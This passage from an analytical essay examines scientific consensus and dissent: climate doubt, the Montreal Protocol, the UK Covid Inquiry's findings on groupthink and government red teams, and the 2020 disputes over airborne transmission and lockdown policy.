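De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that attacking dissenters doesn't address the causes of doubt. Doubt spreads when people have reasons to distrust scientists, such as commercial funding or past misconduct, and accusing critics of bad faith may deepen the distrust. Many disputes that look scientific are also really about policy, so more agreement among scientists wouldn't settle them. Someone can accept everything the IPCC has published and still oppose a carbon tax because she cares more about energy prices or thinks other countries should act first.

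They are right that nobody should use such a test to decide who may speak. The same difficulty arose over dissent from lockdown advice during Covid-19, and arises now when companies call for more evidence before governments regulate AI. But they put too much weight on trust. Many smokers were misled because they trusted the tobacco companies' scientists. It seems better to judge conduct than people. Anyone who wants to influence policy should disclose who paid for the work and publish all the relevant results. That rule would have caught the Marshall Institute's graph without requiring a theory of dissent, and it would not have stopped Singer from arguing his case on Kuwait, where he was right.

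### Acting before the science was settled

Organised doubt works only if governments believe they must wait for certainty, and they did not believe this about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Over the next decade, official estimates of the eventual ozone loss varied between a few per cent and well over 10 per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

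Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve the use of the main CFCs by 1999. That month, research aircraft were still flying from Chile into the ozone hole to find out what had caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had played little part in the talks because scientists had not yet explained it.

The scientific consensus had underestimated ozone depletion. Most researchers had discounted chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, and almost all the models left them out, but those reactions explained the ozone hole. As Oppenheimer and colleagues point out, a few scientists had worried about them, but official assessments had played down the uncertainty, much as the IPCC later did with ice sheets. If governments had waited for scientists to agree before 1985, the consensus they were waiting for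 would have been wrong.

A 50% cut would not have been enough, but the treaty required its members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Because members could revise the treaty, they avoided much of Zollman's trade-off between speed and reliability.

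CFCs were unusually easy to limit, however, and no one has found as convenient a way to replace coal and oil. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell the substitutes.

### Fear of the doubters

Organised doubt may itself help to hide tail risk. Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and three colleagues argued in *Seepage* (2015) that years of attacks had made climate scientists too cautious. They suggested three ways this could happen. Scientists called alarmists may play down their findings to avoid fitting the stereotype. A loud minority can make everyone else overestimate how common its view is. And scientists who think themselves immune to propaganda may still adjust what they write because they expect the propaganda to sway the public.

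Their main example is the "pause". From about 2006, opponents of climate policy claimed that global warming had stopped, although many indicators showed that it was continuing (Lewandowsky and Oreskes, 2016). Scientists began to publish papers on the "pause" or "hiatus", often to explain why it didn't matter. Lewandowsky and his co-authors think that scientists who adopted the word had accepted their opponents' description of an ordinary fluctuation.

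Other climate scientists disagreed. John Fyfe and ten colleagues replied in 2016 that surface warming really had slowed in the early 2000s and that explaining the slowdown was normal science. One of them was Michael Mann, who has faced more attacks than almost anyone else in the field and is unlikely to have given in to them. Scientists can investigate a question their opponents raised without having been intimidated into it.

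Hansen (2007) also reported seeing this pressure at work. He described a "John Mercer effect", named after a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice might disintegrate. It seemed to Hansen that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist gained more authority, and that those who played down the dangers of climate change did better at winning grants. Brysse and colleagues likewise suggest that fear of accusations from contrarians partly explains scientists' caution. But their main explanation, the norm of restraint, would apply even without contrarians. Oreskes co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, *Seepage* and the studies by Brysse and O'Reilly, so these works are not fully independent of one another.

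A proper test would compare what scientists believe in private with what they publish together. Bamber's experts answered privately, and for strong warming the upper end of their likely range for sea-level rise from the ice sheets was 94 centimetres, compared with 35 in the IPCC's 2013 report. Scientists holding back in public would produce such a gap, but the experts may also have raised their estimates because of the ice-cliff theory, which appeared after the 2013 report and which later research has weakened.

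## British pandemic planning before Covid-19

The people who prepared Britain for a pandemic met little outside challenge, unlike climate scientists, who had to defend their work against organised opponents. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness and first for responding quickly to an epidemic. A few months later, when the government first needed its pandemic strategy, it all but abandoned it. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, blamed groupthink for part of this failure in her *Module 1 report* (2024). Hers is probably the fullest official finding of groupthink in preparations for a catastrophe. The Inquiry heard 68 witnesses and disclosed more than 18,000 documents, mostly about the decade before January 2020.

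### Three shared beliefs

Hallett found that the Cabinet Office, the health department and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had agreed on three points and were wrong about all of them. They thought that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any other disease, and that there was no need to study in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work.

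British planners took "well prepared" to mean able to manage a very large number of deaths, and they gave little thought to preventing them. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*, the only national pandemic strategy, assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. The planners aimed to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

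The belief about influenza came from the national risk assessments, which contained only two scenarios for human disease. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease would kill 200. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 the health department's own committee on dangerous pathogens had called a new outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still used SARS as its sole model. The risk assessments also repeatedly stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received it and doubts that anybody wrote it.

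Planning for influenza was reasonable. Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk, and experts throughout the Western world agreed. But she argues that SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, so somebody should have planned for that too.

The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011 said it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus. It called for healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible, and it never mentioned suppression, which means restricting contact so strictly that infections fall. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, but he may well be right, because a plan for a coronavirus would have been little help if it had also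 treated the virus as unstoppable.

Some of this was deliberate. Ministers preferred to advise people rather than use legal force, and they confirmed that policy in 2017. That preference is a value judgement, and people can defend it without groupthink. But ministers made it without investigating the possible drawbacks and benefits of the alternatives.

### Advisers who answered only what officials asked

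The government had many scientific advisers, but officials decided what most of them worked on. One of the main committees, NERVTAG, dealt with new respiratory viruses. Peter Horby, its chair from 2018, said that the health department commissioned most of its business and did not encourage members to look beyond those requests. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said these tasks filled the agenda and left no time to consider viruses other than influenza, or the full range of possible responses.

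Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG before Horby, defended this arrangement. He thought an official committee should keep to its brief and that departments should think harder about the questions they asked. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer from 2019, preferred an "80/20 rule", under which advisers would spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and the rest on matters it hadn't raised. Hallett agreed with Whitty.

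Van-Tam's rule keeps scientists useful to officials, but it works only if the officials already know what to ask. Officials who believe that an influenza plan will work for any pandemic will ask about influenza, and they won't learn from the answers that they are wrong, even if no scientist suppresses a doubt. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, said that as far as he knew, the health department had never asked the committee to consider any pandemic other than influenza, although its members had the expertise.

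Whitty's rule of keeping a fifth of scientists' time free might not have been enough either, because they could still have considered lockdowns outside their remit. Whitty told the Inquiry he would be very surprised if, between emergencies, a scientific committee raised something as drastic as mandatory quarantine without a senior politician asking for it.

The number of committees may also have given false reassurance. NERVTAG covered respiratory viruses but not hypothetical future ones. Another group covered diseases that pass between animals and people, and the committee on dangerous pathogens had no remit to look for new threats. Nobody coordinated them between emergencies. Barclay realised afterwards that she had only assumed other groups were discussing what hers was not. A field with many specialised groups can therefore look diverse and still miss a problem, because each group assumes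 another is responsible for it.

The committees were also mostly biomedical, and the government had no comparable source of advice on economic and social effects. Whitty said the scientists who advise during emergencies, himself included, were not competent to assess economic effects. Officials noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that the risk assessments still did not fully cover such effects.

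Many committees gave ministers a single agreed view, and most ministers knew too little to question it. Oliver Letwin, who oversaw much of the government's resilience work until 2016, thought it would have been absurd for him to overrule the scientists. He later wished he had asked whether they were answering the right questions. No outside body checked the plans. Departments assessed themselves, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of emergency planning, did not know how prepared the departments were.

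### Groupthink or unfinished work?

At least nine witnesses, including the former prime minister David Cameron, the former health secretary Jeremy Hunt and Whitty, blamed groupthink, as did one professional institute. Two witnesses rejected the idea: Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures. Hallett does not record their reasons.

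The number of witnesses who blamed groupthink is weak evidence that it occurred. Seven of the nine had held senior government posts during the years in question, and groupthink is a convenient explanation for them because it spreads the blame over everyone. Harries also had an interest, because her agency had taken over the work of Public Health England, which was responsible for much of the planning. Kirchhelle was less involved. Elsewhere in his evidence, he said that the weaknesses were well known by 2020 and that officials had failed to act on warnings because of selective institutional memory.

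Hallett defines groupthink as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way, which could describe almost any shared mistake. She herself writes that groupthink, on its own, is "simply a description of an outcome". It is more informative to ask whether anyone doubted the three beliefs at the time, and what happened to those doubts.

| Belief | Who raised a doubt | What happened next |
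|---|---|---|
| Britain was well prepared | The organisers of Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal in October 2016, found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic | Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 without mentioning this conclusion |
| An influenza plan was enough | Participants in Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for MERS in February 2016, wanted a plan to expand testing and a paper on South Korea's response | The health department assigned the actions to nobody, and the paper never appeared |
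| Lockdowns needed no advance study | In February 2017 ministers asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission | Officials left it out of their work plan |

So people inside the system had questioned all three beliefs, or at least asked for work that would have tested them. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, also wrote to Cameron, the prime minister, in 2013 that the risk assessments did too little to encourage prevention. The letter made little difference, and he repeated the point to officials twice in 2014. He told the Inquiry he had begun to sound like a broken record.

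Hallett concludes that either nobody had thought about the problems, or nobody could persuade enough other people to act on them. Her evidence favours the second explanation. This counts against the view that open disagreement protects a field, because the dissenters had access to the top of government and still failed.

In Exercise Cygnus, more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, and the organisers drew 22 detailed lessons. The government set up a board to act on them by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal then took away more staff, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still unfinished, and officials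 had completed no part of about six of them. The unfinished work included plans for extra capacity in social care.

Hammond also told the Inquiry that her office had lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Limited capacity explains a good deal that might otherwise be put down to groupthink. A small office with too much to do may sensibly plan for the biggest danger it knows about, even if everyone there is aware of others.

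Staff shortages were only part of the problem. Cygnus was an influenza exercise, and it began too late in the imaginary outbreak to test whether anyone could stop the virus. Acting on all 22 of its lessons would have helped hospitals and care homes, but it would not have given Britain a system for mass testing. Duncan Selbie, the chief executive of Public Health England, said his agency had only ever planned for a few hundred cases of a new disease, and that nobody had discussed a mass response with the health secretary. The shared assumptions also affected which work officials dropped. When the health department cut its workload in 2016, it suspended a study of how East Asian countries used quarantine. Officials who took the threat of a coronavirus pandemic seriously would probably have kept it.

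The evidence therefore points to shared assumptions, made worse by narrow remits and a lack of follow-through. There is little evidence that people were afraid to disagree. The advisers Hallett quotes complain about agendas and a lack of time, and none describes a threat to their career.

If shared assumptions were the main problem, it matters where the critics come from. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak and had built a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. Planners in both places believed they could halt a virus. Another British or American influenza specialist would probably have shared most of the committee members' errors, whereas someone who had worked on the Korean outbreak would have drawn on different experience. The participants in Exercise Alice wanted the paper because they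 had seen the value of that experience.

### Red teams, and the critics Britain already had

Hallett calls external challenge the "essential antidote" to groupthink, and recommends that all four governments regularly use red teams from outside government and the civil service. Each team would include some specialists and some people who know little about the subject but are good at analysing arguments. The teams would also look for alternatives, and ministers would receive their views. Outsiders are less likely to have absorbed an institution's assumptions, and they don't have to worry about annoying their managers.

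The British government had already tried something like red teams before Covid-19, which is the best reason to doubt that they will work. The Ministry of Defence published guidance on red teams in 2010, and a review led by the government's chief scientific adviser recommended them for unlikely disasters in 2011. Groups of experts resembling red teams, which some official documents called "challenge groups", then helped to prepare the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. All three assessments still included a huge influenza pandemic but only a tiny outbreak of any other disease. The critics either didn't notice this gap or couldn't get anyone to fill it.

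Hallett suspects that some of these groups, like the scientific committees, were given commissions that were too narrow. Members of the behavioural science group, for instance, had little say in what they examined. This is a fair defence of red teams in principle, but new ones will fail in the same way if officials choose their questions.

Independent reviewers have seen the problem with planning around a single worst case. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, was uneasy about the approach because people might mistake the worst case for a prediction. Officials kept using it. In 2021, with the benefit of hindsight after Covid-19 struck, the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the national risk assessment and recommended several scenarios for each risk.

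Authority seems to matter as much as independence. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials afterwards drew up new rules for making such decisions. The exercise could not continue without an answer from Hunt, who had no medical expertise, whereas Walport had the expertise but could not compel anyone to act. A red team will need someone who must respond to it publicly, particularly since the experiments on devil's advocates suggest that assigned critics may be less persuasive than sincere ones.

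### When ministers should hear the argument

Whitty supported red teams but thought it would be unhelpful to make ministers choose between several competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency". He and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, said that the emergency committee, SAGE, usually gave ministers a consensus that included a range of possibilities and described the uncertainty.

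Hallett replied that this might be true in an emergency, but that the purpose of preparation is to have the argument beforehand, when ministers have time to examine each option, the evidence for it and its likely side effects. She adopted a phrase from the former Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove, who thought politicians should say "Tell me about the debate". Hunt recalled that William Hague, as foreign secretary, had ordered his officials to tell him whenever they disagreed.

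Her answer is good, and it avoids much of Zollman's trade-off between speed and reliability. A year of argument about quarantine would have done very little harm in 2016 but a great deal in March 2020. Two difficulties remain. Whitty said that everybody clamours for scientific advice in an emergency, but that at other times scientists have to elbow their way in. The quarantine study that the health department shelved supports his point. And nobody can settle how a virus that doesn't yet exist will spread or how many people it will kill, so some of the disagreement will have to happen during the emergency, as it did in 2020.

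A range of estimates also offers limited protection against error when the experts who produce it share an assumption. If every member of a committee assumes that a virus can't be stopped, the range will include only unstopped epidemics of different sizes. Ministers would do better to ask what would have to be true for the advice to be wrong.

### What the governments have done since

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed that red teams were effective and promised to strengthen its central red-teaming capability. It pointed to an existing team in the Ministry of Defence and to a new course that had taught more than 680 civil servants about challenging assumptions and avoiding groupthink. It also promised eight permanent expert groups, with independent chairs and control over their own agendas, to question the risk assessments. That would remedy Horby and Barclay's complaint. But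 the government did not mention bringing in outside red teams, as Markson (2025) pointed out in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

The recommendation in that headline was for an independent body, set up by law, to advise all four governments and inspect their preparations. The UK Government decided against it in July 2025. It said that expert panels, each with a chair from outside government, would instead examine the plans for major risks one at a time from April 2026. The table compares these panels and the government's own red teams with what Hallett recommended.

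| | Hallett's red teams | Government red teams | Expert panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who criticises | People from outside government | Government Office for Science leads; no requirement for outsiders | Experts, with an outside chair |
| When they are used | Regularly, across all emergency planning | Case by case, when the Cabinet Office or a department wants them | For each major risk in turn |
| Who learns the result | Ministers | Not specified | The public, unless the material is secret |

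Members of an internal team can see secret plans and know how departments work, and officials may find it easier to confide in them. But they may also share the assumptions they are supposed to question. The "case by case" arrangement is flawed because a department must suspect a plan before it will ask anyone to test it. In 2019, when Britain ranked second in the world, the health department would have had little reason to ask for a red team on influenza.

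The panels are therefore closer to Hallett's remedy than the official red teams are. They don't depend on a department having doubts, and the government has promised to publish their conclusions and what it did in response. Publication should make it harder for officials to lose recommendations the way they lost those from Exercise Alice. However, the Cabinet Office still commissions the panels, through its training academy, and no law prevents a future government from dropping them when it needs the staff elsewhere.

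By July 2025 the UK Government had set up five of the eight expert groups. It planned to test red teams that autumn and to have a broader capability ready by autumn 2026. It had also promised to use alternative scenarios more, although it still considered a single "reasonable worst case" the right benchmark for general planning, according to Markson. In November 2025 the Inquiry's second report also proposed a register of experts from all four nations who would be willing to advise in an emergency, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*. A register could widen the choice of critics if officials look beyond the people they already know.

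Scotland has moved slowly on red teams in particular. In the Scottish Government's January 2026 progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), ministers said only that they were still working with the UK government on the capacity for red teams, and that academics and others had held workshops on subjects such as misinformation. By July the Scottish Government had completed six of the nine recommendations that applied to it, five of them since January, but red teams were not among those five. It had also taken part in a trial of independent reviews, which the UK government was by then developing into a Catastrophic Risks Assurance Programme.

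## Two scientific disputes during Covid-19

Two groups of scientists challenged the official advice on Covid-19 in 2020. One told the World Health Organization (WHO) that the virus was spreading through the air, and they were right. The other told the British prime minister not to lock the country down again, and most of the later evidence is against that advice. Both groups had distinguished members and complained that the authorities dismissed them, which raises the question of whether anyone could have told at the time which dissent was useful and which was harmful.

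### Droplets and aerosols

People release wet particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk and cough. In early 2020, most infection-control specialists believed that the virus travelled mainly in large droplets, which land on someone's face or on a surface that people then touch. Large droplets fall within a metre or two, so the remedies are distance, handwashing and plastic screens. Aerosol scientists believed that people also inhaled the virus in particles small enough to float. Like cigarette smoke, these particles are most concentrated near their source but can fill a closed room. Distance therefore helps only partly, so people also need ventilation, filters and well-fitting masks.

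On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted on social media, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In a scientific brief that week, it cited an analysis that reported no airborne transmission among 75,465 cases in China. This was weak evidence, because investigators who trace close contacts mostly find infections among close contacts.

There were better arguments for the droplet account. Michael Klompas and two other Boston doctors wrote in the medical journal JAMA that July that each infected person gave the virus to two or three others on average, far fewer than with measles, which is airborne. Most people who lived with a patient were not infected. But the average of two or three came from most patients infecting nobody and a few infecting dozens. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington state, one of them with symptoms. Of the other 60, 52 probably or certainly caught Covid-19,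 and two people died. It is hard to see how one singer's droplets could have landed on so many people.

In a video call in April, the physicist Lidia Morawska and a group of specialists tried to persuade the WHO that aerosols spread the virus, but failed. On 6 July she and Donald Milton, an expert on airborne infection, published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, backed by 239 scientists, many of whom worked in aerosol physics or engineering. Morawska and Milton admitted that the evidence for aerosols was incomplete, but pointed out that the evidence for droplets and surfaces was too. They asked for better ventilation, air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, and less crowding.

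The WHO shifted its position gradually.

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Covid-19 is not airborne, except during some medical procedures |
| July 2020 | Nobody can rule out short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms |
| April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, including in badly ventilated rooms |
| December 2021 | The public guidance uses the word "airborne" for spread beyond conversational distance |
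| April 2024 | New terminology for all diseases drops the size limit between droplets and aerosols |

### The five-micron mistake

The WHO's guidance treated particles larger than 5 microns (five thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that soon fell, and smaller ones as aerosols. Physicists knew this was wrong. A small particle's falling speed in still air rises roughly with the square of its diameter. Released 1.5 metres above the floor, a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to land, a 20-micron one about two minutes, and a 100-micron droplet about six seconds. The boundary between particles that float and particles that drop is therefore much nearer 100 microns than 5.

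In *How did we get here* (2021), the rhetoric researcher Katie Randall, the historian Thomas Ewing and several aerosol scientists traced the origin of the error. In the 1930s the engineer William Wells had put the boundary at about 100 microns. Later research on tuberculosis found that only particles smaller than about 5 microns get deep enough into the lungs to cause that disease. Randall and her co-authors think that public health officials then confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. Doctors passed on the 5-micron figure in textbooks for decades. The virus that causes Covid-19 can infect the nose and throat as well as the lungs.

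This was a correlated error caused by shared training. Infection-control specialists in different countries could sincerely agree and still be wrong, because they had all learned the same number. The physicists found the mistake because they had learned their number in a different field. This is one of the best examples for the pluralists' argument, and a better one than nuclear winter, where the climate modellers who corrected the first estimates came from the same field as the people who made them.

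### What the delay cost

Better ventilation can make a large difference. In a standard model that builds on Wells's work, a person's chance of infection in a room with well-mixed air is

1 − e^(−*Iqpt*/*Q*),

where *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the number of infectious doses each gives off per hour, *p* the volume of air a person breathes per hour, *t* the time in hours and *Q* the flow of fresh air. Suppose one pupil gives off 25 doses an hour, everyone breathes half a cubic metre an hour, the lesson lasts two hours and the room gets 100 cubic metres of fresh air an hour. Each classmate then has a 22% chance of infection. Doubling the fresh air cuts it to 12%.

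Evidence from real schools offers some support. Jenna Gettings and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 169 primary schools in Georgia in late 2020 and found 39% fewer cases in those that had improved their ventilation. But the schools had chosen whether to do this, so the ones that did may have been more careful in other ways.

The WHO's delay in calling the virus airborne very probably led to more deaths, but nobody can reliably estimate how many from these figures without knowing how much of the spread occurred through shared air and what governments would have done with better advice. Some governments didn't wait for the WHO. Japan was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact by the spring of 2020. The British government was slower, judging by the campaign posters reproduced in Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. Its slogan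 was "Hands, Face, Space" in September 2020, and it had added "Fresh Air" by March 2021. An earlier change by the WHO might have achieved less than the physicists hoped, since many schools and offices still had poor ventilation long after it changed its mind. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, later said she regretted that it had not called the virus airborne much sooner.

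### England's autumn decision

SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, met on 21 September 2020. According to the *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), infections were rising in every age group and might be doubling every seven days. The committee listed measures to consider, including a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level. According to The Week's *Revealed*, only one of the listed measures, advice to work from home, became national policy the next day.

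Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had already limited gatherings in England to six people, although SAGE had warned that this was unlikely to work. *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025), a summary of the Inquiry's findings, reports that Johnson changed his mind repeatedly over the next six weeks about whether to go further. A four-week lockdown began on 5 November.

Hallett concluded in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the Inquiry's second report, that a circuit-breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe. She thought the lockdown "might conceivably have been avoided altogether". She did not estimate in that statement how many deaths the autumn delay caused. Her estimate of 23,000 deaths in England is for a one-week delay in March. It comes from modelling, and according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module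 Reports*, the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how the report had presented its modelling.

"Conceivably" seems the right word. The Office for National Statistics estimated that one person in 500 in England had the virus in mid-September and one in 90 at the end of October, so infections were doubling about every 17 days. If a two-week circuit-breaker had halved infections, they would have taken another 17 days to return to their starting level, and England would have gained about a month. If infections had fallen by only a quarter, it would have gained three weeks. A circuit-breaker in late September would therefore have left England facing much the same decision in late October, unless ministers had used the time to bring in better measures.

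Wales and Northern Ireland tried short lockdowns. Wales began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October, and still had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. Northern Ireland's government chose four weeks when its advisers wanted six, then let the restrictions lapse for a week, during which cases rose by 25%. Hallett blames late starts and early relaxation, and she may well be right, but neither example shows that a short lockdown could have replaced a longer one. Scotland avoided a national lockdown that autumn by imposing strict local measures quickly.

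### Did the dissenters cause the delay?

On the evening before SAGE met, Johnson held a video call on whether the government should intervene. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023) lists five scientists as guests, besides his two chief advisers, Patrick Vallance and Christopher Whitty. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both professors at Oxford, opposed another lockdown. John Edmunds and Angela McLean belonged to the official modelling group. Anders Tegnell ran Sweden's comparatively relaxed response, but he wrote that the government should intervene, and he called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing.

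Participants remember the call differently. Gupta said that every expert except Edmunds agreed about the merits of the Swedish approach, according to GB News' *Covid*. McLean told the Inquiry that scientists had urged a circuit-breaker on the call and that she didn't remember Johnson replying, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

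In her statement, Hallett blames the government's failure to act in time. She doesn't say that Gupta and Heneghan talked Johnson out of a circuit-breaker, or mention them at all. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* doesn't mention them either. In the second volume of the full report, she mentions the call without criticism, as an example of ministers being "proactive in seeking an alternative view".

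Another, simpler explanation is that politicians who disliked lockdowns went looking for scientists who agreed with them. According to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021), Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, opposed a circuit-breaker and arranged the call so that Johnson would hear from sceptics. The dissenters may have made it easier for Johnson to do what he already wanted, but the evidence doesn't show that he would have acted sooner without them.

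The episode does show a problem with Michael Gove's advice that politicians should ask to hear the debate. In July 2020 Vallance had written in his private notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", and the argument over the circuit-breaker was about doubling times. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask his advisers which one to believe and end up relying on a single person.

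SAGE avoided this by giving ministers an agreed view. The modeller Mark Woolhouse complained that its minutes left out minority opinions and so pushed policy towards a single option. Whitty replied that he and Vallance described the range of opinion to Johnson in person, and that officials could watch the meetings. Hallett sided mostly with Whitty. She thought that reaching consensus made the advice stronger, and by one estimate it added at most two days. But she wants future minutes to state how confident the scientists are, explain what they are unsure about and offer ministers several options. That would have suited Johnson better than a debate between professors, because he could have compared each option's likely results without judging the epidemiology.

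### The case against lockdown

Gupta argued in a paper for the call that eliminating the virus was impossible and that restrictions lasting until a vaccine arrived would do enormous social and economic harm. She proposed protecting vulnerable people while those at low risk caught the virus and became immune, until it was no more dangerous than influenza.

She developed this two weeks later with Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard in the Great Barrington Declaration. They signed it on 4 October at a free-market think tank in Massachusetts, too late to have influenced the September decision. Under their policy of "focused protection", care homes would test staff often and employ people who had already recovered from Covid, older people would have groceries delivered, and everyone else would go back to normal life. They blamed lockdowns for missed cancer screening, fewer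 childhood vaccinations and worse mental health, and said that working-class and young people bore most of the burden.

Lockdown's critics were right about many of the harms, and somebody inside the system should have been asking the same questions. Hallett listed delayed diagnoses, greater inequality and damage to mental health among the effects of lockdown, and found that no British government had studied them seriously enough beforehand. The Scottish government's advisory group had no experts in health economics or ethics.

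Their alternative was much weaker. England has about 10 million people over 65. If the virus had reached a tenth of them and killed 5% of those it infected, 50,000 would have died. The plan therefore depended on keeping older people apart from their families, carers and nurses while the virus spread freely among everyone else, and the Declaration included only a few sentences on how to do this. Opponents made the same objection that month in the John Snow Memorandum, an open letter in *The Lancet*. Gupta had also admitted in her paper for Johnson that nobody could measure how close the country was to herd immunity, so ministers couldn't have known how long the policy would last.

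The complaint of suppression is partly justified. Four days after the Declaration appeared, Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, called its authors "fringe" in an email and asked for a "quick and devastating published take down" of its premises. Scientists are entitled to rebut each other, but Collins ran the agency that funds much of American medical research, and researchers who agreed with the Declaration might reasonably have worried about their grants. Bhattacharya became the agency's director in 2025.

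The complaint is harder to sustain in Britain. The Cabinet Office invited Heneghan to discussions as early as April 2020, and he kept talking to Johnson and his aides until 1 November. He had more access than most scientists outside the official committees, including the aerosol physicists. Spiked's *we still need to reckon with the folly of lockdown* (2024) accuses the Inquiry of treating him with contempt and wrongly says his only involvement in the government's response was one video call.

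### Could anyone have told them apart?

Officials could have asked simpler questions than those in Biddle and Leuschner's test for harmful dissent, beginning with whether the dissenters were experts.

Medical credentials would have been a bad guide to both disputes. An official who trusted only doctors would have dismissed the physicists, although how long a particle floats is a question for physics. Gupta, by contrast, was a professor of epidemiology who had worked on malaria, HIV and influenza (*Witness Statement of Professor Sunetra Gupta*, 2023). It would have been better to ask who had expertise in the exact point at issue. That works for aerosols, but nobody was an expert in separating a quarter of a country from the rest for months. The official experts had also been wrong to think, in early 2020, that they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave, as Vallance admitted,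 according to the BBC.

Governments also tend to consult the experts they already know. Vallance acknowledged this about SAGE, and the modeller Leon Danon thought its modelling group relied too heavily on two London institutions. Hallett wants open applications for her proposed register of experts. The UK Government (2026) replied that it already keeps such a register and will refresh it, but that open calls are a longer-term ambition because they could attract more applicants than it can assess. A register would help only if it included people like ventilation engineers, whom few would think of as pandemic experts before a pandemic.

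A second approach is to check the dissenters' predictions. In May 2020, Gupta told the website UnHerd that the virus probably killed closer to one in 10,000 of the people it infected than one in 1,000. About one in 1,900 of the British population had already died of it, so her lower figure was impossible even if everybody had been infected. In September, she proposed that extraordinary measures would be justified only if Covid-19 was deadlier than influenza. The measures were justified by that standard, because the Office for National Statistics soon reported that from January to August Covid-19 had killed more than three times as many people in England and Wales as influenza and pneumonia combined.

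But the same check could have misled an official that autumn. On 21 September Vallance warned that if cases doubled every week, there would be 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. In mid-October there were about 17,000 confirmed cases a day, which seemed to vindicate the sceptics. By mid-November about 400 people a day were dying, twice as many as he had warned of, but the lockdown had already started. When Johnson announced the lockdown, his advisers showed a scenario with up to 4,000 deaths a day, and Heneghan pointed out that it was out of date and already far too high. Hallett also criticises the government for using worst-case scenarios to justify the lockdown, because people took them for forecasts.

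In the dispute over aerosols, the two sides disagreed about what would count as a test, and new data would not settle the matter until they agreed on which data mattered. Heneghan was on the WHO's side this time. In a WHO-funded review published in March 2021, he and his co-authors said they could draw no firm conclusion about airborne spread without more samples of live virus from the air. Trisha Greenhalgh and five colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, though everyone accepts that both are airborne.

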